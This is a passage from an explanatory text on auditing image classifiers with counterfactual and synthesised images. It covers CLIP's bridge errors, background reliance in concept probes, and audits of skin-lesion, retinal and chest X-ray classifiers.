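Augustin and colleagues did test this for some other background features, by adding them to photographs of different classes. These features were directions in the last hidden layer. They are found by multiplying each activation by its weight in the class's logit, then identifying the main ways in which the results vary across the class's training images. Increasing a direction associated with water raised the confidence in "great white shark" from 0.02 to 0.29 for a photograph of a fireboat, and from 0.09 to 0.41 for one of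 an alligator. The classifier labelled both altered images "great white shark", although neither had gained any features of a shark. Increasing a direction associated with jets of water raised the confidence in "fireboat" from 0.00 to 0.97 for a photograph of a grey whale.

Counterfactual images for a whole class can reveal the same kind of flaw. An article on the website Machine Learning for Science describes an image that DVCE changed until a classifier labelled it "bee". The edit added flowers but no bee, and many of the classifier's training images of bees also showed flowers.

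### Stone bridges that CLIP calls steel

Augustin and colleagues found a different kind of error in CLIP, which they used as a zero-shot classifier, without training on ImageNet's labels. Comparing it with an ordinary ImageNet classifier had exposed CLIP's "wooden spoon" error. In the same comparison, the images produced for "steel arch bridge" showed stone bridges, which belong to the ImageNet class "viaduct". Replacing the ordinary classifier with a vision transformer gave similar images, so the error did not depend on which classifier CLIP was compared with.

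CLIP made the same error on many real photographs of arch bridges found by searching LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web. It also classified seven of the 50 viaduct images in ImageNet's validation set (14 per cent) as steel arch bridges. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 26 per cent.

To find out what separated the two classes, the researchers changed misclassified photographs until CLIP classified them as "viaduct". CLIP's confidence in "viaduct" rose from 0.00 to 0.99 for a photograph from the web and from 0.18 to 0.99 for one from ImageNet. The main difference seemed to be the shape of the arch. This suggests that CLIP distinguishes the two classes partly by shape and so misclassifies some narrow stone bridges as steel ones.

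The real photographs confirm the mistake but not this explanation. Sorting photographs of stone bridges by the shape of their arches and comparing the error rates would test it directly. Augustin and colleagues also suspect that the class name contributes, because CLIP gives high scores to images that match only part of a name. For example, it classifies waffles as "waffle iron". Both explanations could be right, since a prominent arch may match the word "arch". Changing the name to "steel bridge" and repeating the search would show how much that word matters.

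The waffle example also shows why a second classifier is an imperfect reference. When the researchers looked for real photographs of waffles, the ordinary classifier was confident that some also showed a waffle iron. They suggest that the classifier had learned the association from ImageNet's training images.

An image can appear misclassified because its label is wrong. EVA-02, a vision transformer, classified 90.05 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Augustin and colleagues took images it had apparently misclassified and changed them until the model assigned them the labelled class. From the results, they concluded that most of its errors came from wrong labels or from images that showed several objects. They did not report a count, so the exact proportion is uncertain.

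### Backgrounds in concept directions

Researchers can also use activation maximisation to audit a direction they have named after a concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied such directions in a late layer of a ResNet-50. For each of 148 kinds of object, they collected 50 images with the object and 50 without it, and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart by their activations. The probe's weight vector is the concept direction. Researchers often judge a concept direction by its probe's accuracy. In this study, the probes averaged 81 per cent accuracy on new images.

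To see what a direction represents, they searched for

x* = argmax f(x)·v / ‖f(x)‖

where f(x) is the list of activations in the layer. Dividing by its length rewards an image for activating the right combination of neurons rather than for producing large activations overall. The synthesised images for "boat" showed water, those for "car" showed roads and vegetation, and those for "horse" showed grass or hay.

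The researchers then tested whether the probes depended on such features. They collected 50 horse-free images that the "horse" probe had wrongly classified as containing a horse, and trained a second probe to distinguish them from other images without horses. They did the same for the other objects. The second probes were trained without any images of their target object, yet they detected it with an average accuracy of 74 per cent. Their directions were also similar to those of the original probes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

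The two probes may share more than background. The images that fooled the "horse" probe may have included cows, for example, whose bodies share some real features with those of horses. A more direct test, in a separate set of runs, replaced the background of each test image with a random one. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83 to 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Pasting an object onto a new background can itself confuse a network, but this probably does not explain the whole drop. Probes trained to respond at the object's position fell only from 63 to 59 per cent, so they did better than the ordinary probes on the altered images. The images synthesised for these position-trained probes also showed less background.

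Another way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations for images without the object from the average for images with it. The resulting direction is closely related to the pattern that excludes suppressor variables, but it also includes everything that usually accompanies the object. Its accuracy fell from 80 to 54 per cent on random backgrounds.

Heatmaps showed at least one problem that the images synthesised by activation maximisation did not make clear. The "building" probe often relied on the upper corners of an image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

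These results describe the probes, so they do not prove that the ResNet-50 itself recognises cars by roads. The directions are still somewhat connected to its predictions, since moving the activations along the "dog" direction raised the probability of dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 50 per cent for most unrelated classes. Anyone who uses a named direction as a unit should therefore check what it responds to before drawing conclusions from its name.

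### Skin-lesion classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues conducted the most thorough of the medical audits, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. A journal version followed in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. The team examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two came from smartphone apps, two from academic research, and one was a smaller version of a competition winner.

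The team used 20,260 ISIC images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. For each classifier and each image set, the researchers trained a generator, based on progressive exaggeration, to turn each image into a "benign" version and a "malignant" one. Comparing these two versions with each other, rather than with the original, cancels out changes that the generator makes to every image.

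The new version also fixes a weakness in the original method, which trains the generator to produce images that look like real ones with the same classifier output. That training can reward the generator for adding features common in those real images, even if the features don't affect the classifier's output. The new version only requires the images to look real, so a change must affect the classifier's output to be rewarded.

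Two dermatologists removed images with visible artefacts. To compare the classifiers on the same cases, the team kept an image only if the versions for all five classifiers passed. This left 100 images from ISIC and 92 from Fitzpatrick17k, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The dermatologists then examined the pairs independently, in random order, without knowing which classifier was involved or which version it had classified as malignant. They chose the version that looked more like melanoma and described every difference they noticed, at first in free text, which the team later grouped into a list of standard attributes. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

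All five classifiers responded to how dark the lesion was, and the dermatologists noted this difference in most pairs. The classifiers usually rated darker lesions as more malignant, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier, on dermatoscope images, which were not in its training data. Several classifiers also responded to the number of colours in the lesion or to irregular networks of pigment, both of which dermatologists use.

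Other influences were harder to justify, including hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint across the image. Darker surrounding skin consistently made the classifiers more likely to rate clinical photographs as malignant. The effect was most prominent in the competition-style classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. The counterfactuals could not separate skin tone from lighting, because the generator may change both together. Reliance on either would be a problem if it made the classifier less accurate for people with darker skin.

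The team confirmed one of these findings by changing the colour of all 20,260 ISIC images directly. Making the images pinker lowered the risk predicted by DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, and raised the risk predicted by Scanoma, one of the apps. The counterfactuals had shown the same effects. This is good evidence because the colour shift is a simple calculation that does not involve the generator.

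The sizes of the effects matched less well. The dermatologists noticed a difference in pinkness most often for the competition-style classifier, in 42 per cent of its pairs, but the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, lowering its output by up to 0.17. How often an attribute appears in counterfactual images therefore does not measure how strongly it affects the classifier. The frequency also depends on how common the attribute is, how easily the generator can change it and how easily people can see it.

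DeGrave and colleagues could not test most of the other attributes this way, because they had no reliable method for changing skin texture or pigment networks alone. When they retrained a generator, the same attributes changed, which makes it less likely that the findings came from a random quirk of one training run. Patterns that dermatologists could not see or describe would still be missing from the results.

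The audit also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as melanoma partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it. It misclassified another partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. Of these features, a developer would probably want the classifier to ignore only the lack of grooves.

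### Eye photographs and chest X-rays

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) used StylEx to study eight prediction tasks. Some were familiar to doctors, such as detecting cataracts in photographs of the eye. Others were tasks that doctors do not normally learn, such as predicting sex from a photograph of the retina.

| Images | Number of images | Predictions |
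|---|---|---|
| Outside of the eye | 151,267 | Cataract, high blood sugar, low haemoglobin |
| Retina | 119,092 | Sex, smoking, high blood pressure |
| Chest X-rays, India and US | 282,604 | Any abnormality |
| Chest X-rays, Boston | 162,639 | Race |

The researchers wanted to study only classifiers that had learned a strong signal, which they measured by the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. They aimed for about 80 per cent, but the classifiers ranged from 70 per cent for high blood sugar to 97 per cent for abnormal X-rays. Explanations of the weaker classifiers may therefore be less informative about the medical condition.

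The researchers selected the StylEx attributes that moved a prediction by more than 0.15 in the largest share of images. They discarded attributes that moved the prediction in opposite directions in different images, because these often made the images unrealistic. This filter could also remove a real feature whose effect depends on the rest of the image.

A panel then discussed what each attribute showed and why it might help the classifier. It included an ophthalmologist, a radiologist, machine-learning engineers and social scientists. Unlike the dermatologists in the skin-lesion audit, its members worked together and aimed for consensus, so their judgements were not independent.

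Some attributes matched what doctors already know, which makes them useful checks. The cataract classifier responded to spoke-shaped opacities in the lens, and the X-ray classifier to an enlarged heart.

Other attributes probably reflected who was in the dataset or how the images were taken. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. It also made the classifier more likely to predict that the person was female, and low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age. The panel therefore suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex and age. Comparing women of the same age with and without eyeliner would test this more directly.

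The exposure of a chest X-ray also affected whether the model classified it as abnormal. The panel attributed this to portable machines, which hospitals often use for sicker patients and which produce images of more variable quality. The paper describes the effect as overexposure in one place and underexposure in another, so anyone trying to correct the flaw would first have to measure it again.

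The sex classifier associated more visible blood vessels beneath the retina with men, the opposite of what earlier research suggests. The panel proposed that this might be because short-sightedness or pigmentation differed between the men and women in the dataset. Lang and colleagues present such explanations as hypotheses for later studies and say that their method cannot establish causes. They compared the attributes with published research but did not test them with separate edits or new photographs, so their findings are less certain than the effect of colour on the skin-lesion classifiers.

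More recent medical work has focused on image quality. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025) used classifier-guided diffusion to alter retinal images. Ophthalmologists could hardly distinguish the results from real images, and the changes contained clinically meaningful information. However, a change can look realistic even if the classifier does not rely on it.

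*PRISM* (Havaei, 2025) describes a method that uses text to guide Stable Diffusion, for example to show a patient's chest X-ray without a particular disease. Because the text determines the edit, the image alone does not explain any classifier. An auditor could still use the method to test whether a classifier relies on a suspected feature, with images that the classifier did not help create.

### The order of an audit

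The audits begin with a specific question, such as why CLIP misclassifies viaducts or what activates neuron 870. The auditors then generate images and look for a change that recurs across several starting photographs. Where possible, people describe the changes before they learn what the classifier predicted, as the dermatologists did. The auditors propose a feature only after these steps, then test it on evidence they did not use to find it.

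For the fiddler crab, the next step would be to collect photographs of crabs on mud, rock and grass, and photographs of empty sand. The first set would show how often the classifier fails without sand, and the second would show how often sand alone produces the wrong answer. About 100 random photographs of each kind would be enough to estimate an error rate to within 10 percentage points, and nearly 400 would be needed to estimate it to within 5. The last step would be to retrain the classifier and use the repair gain to check whether removing the supposed flaw improves accuracy.
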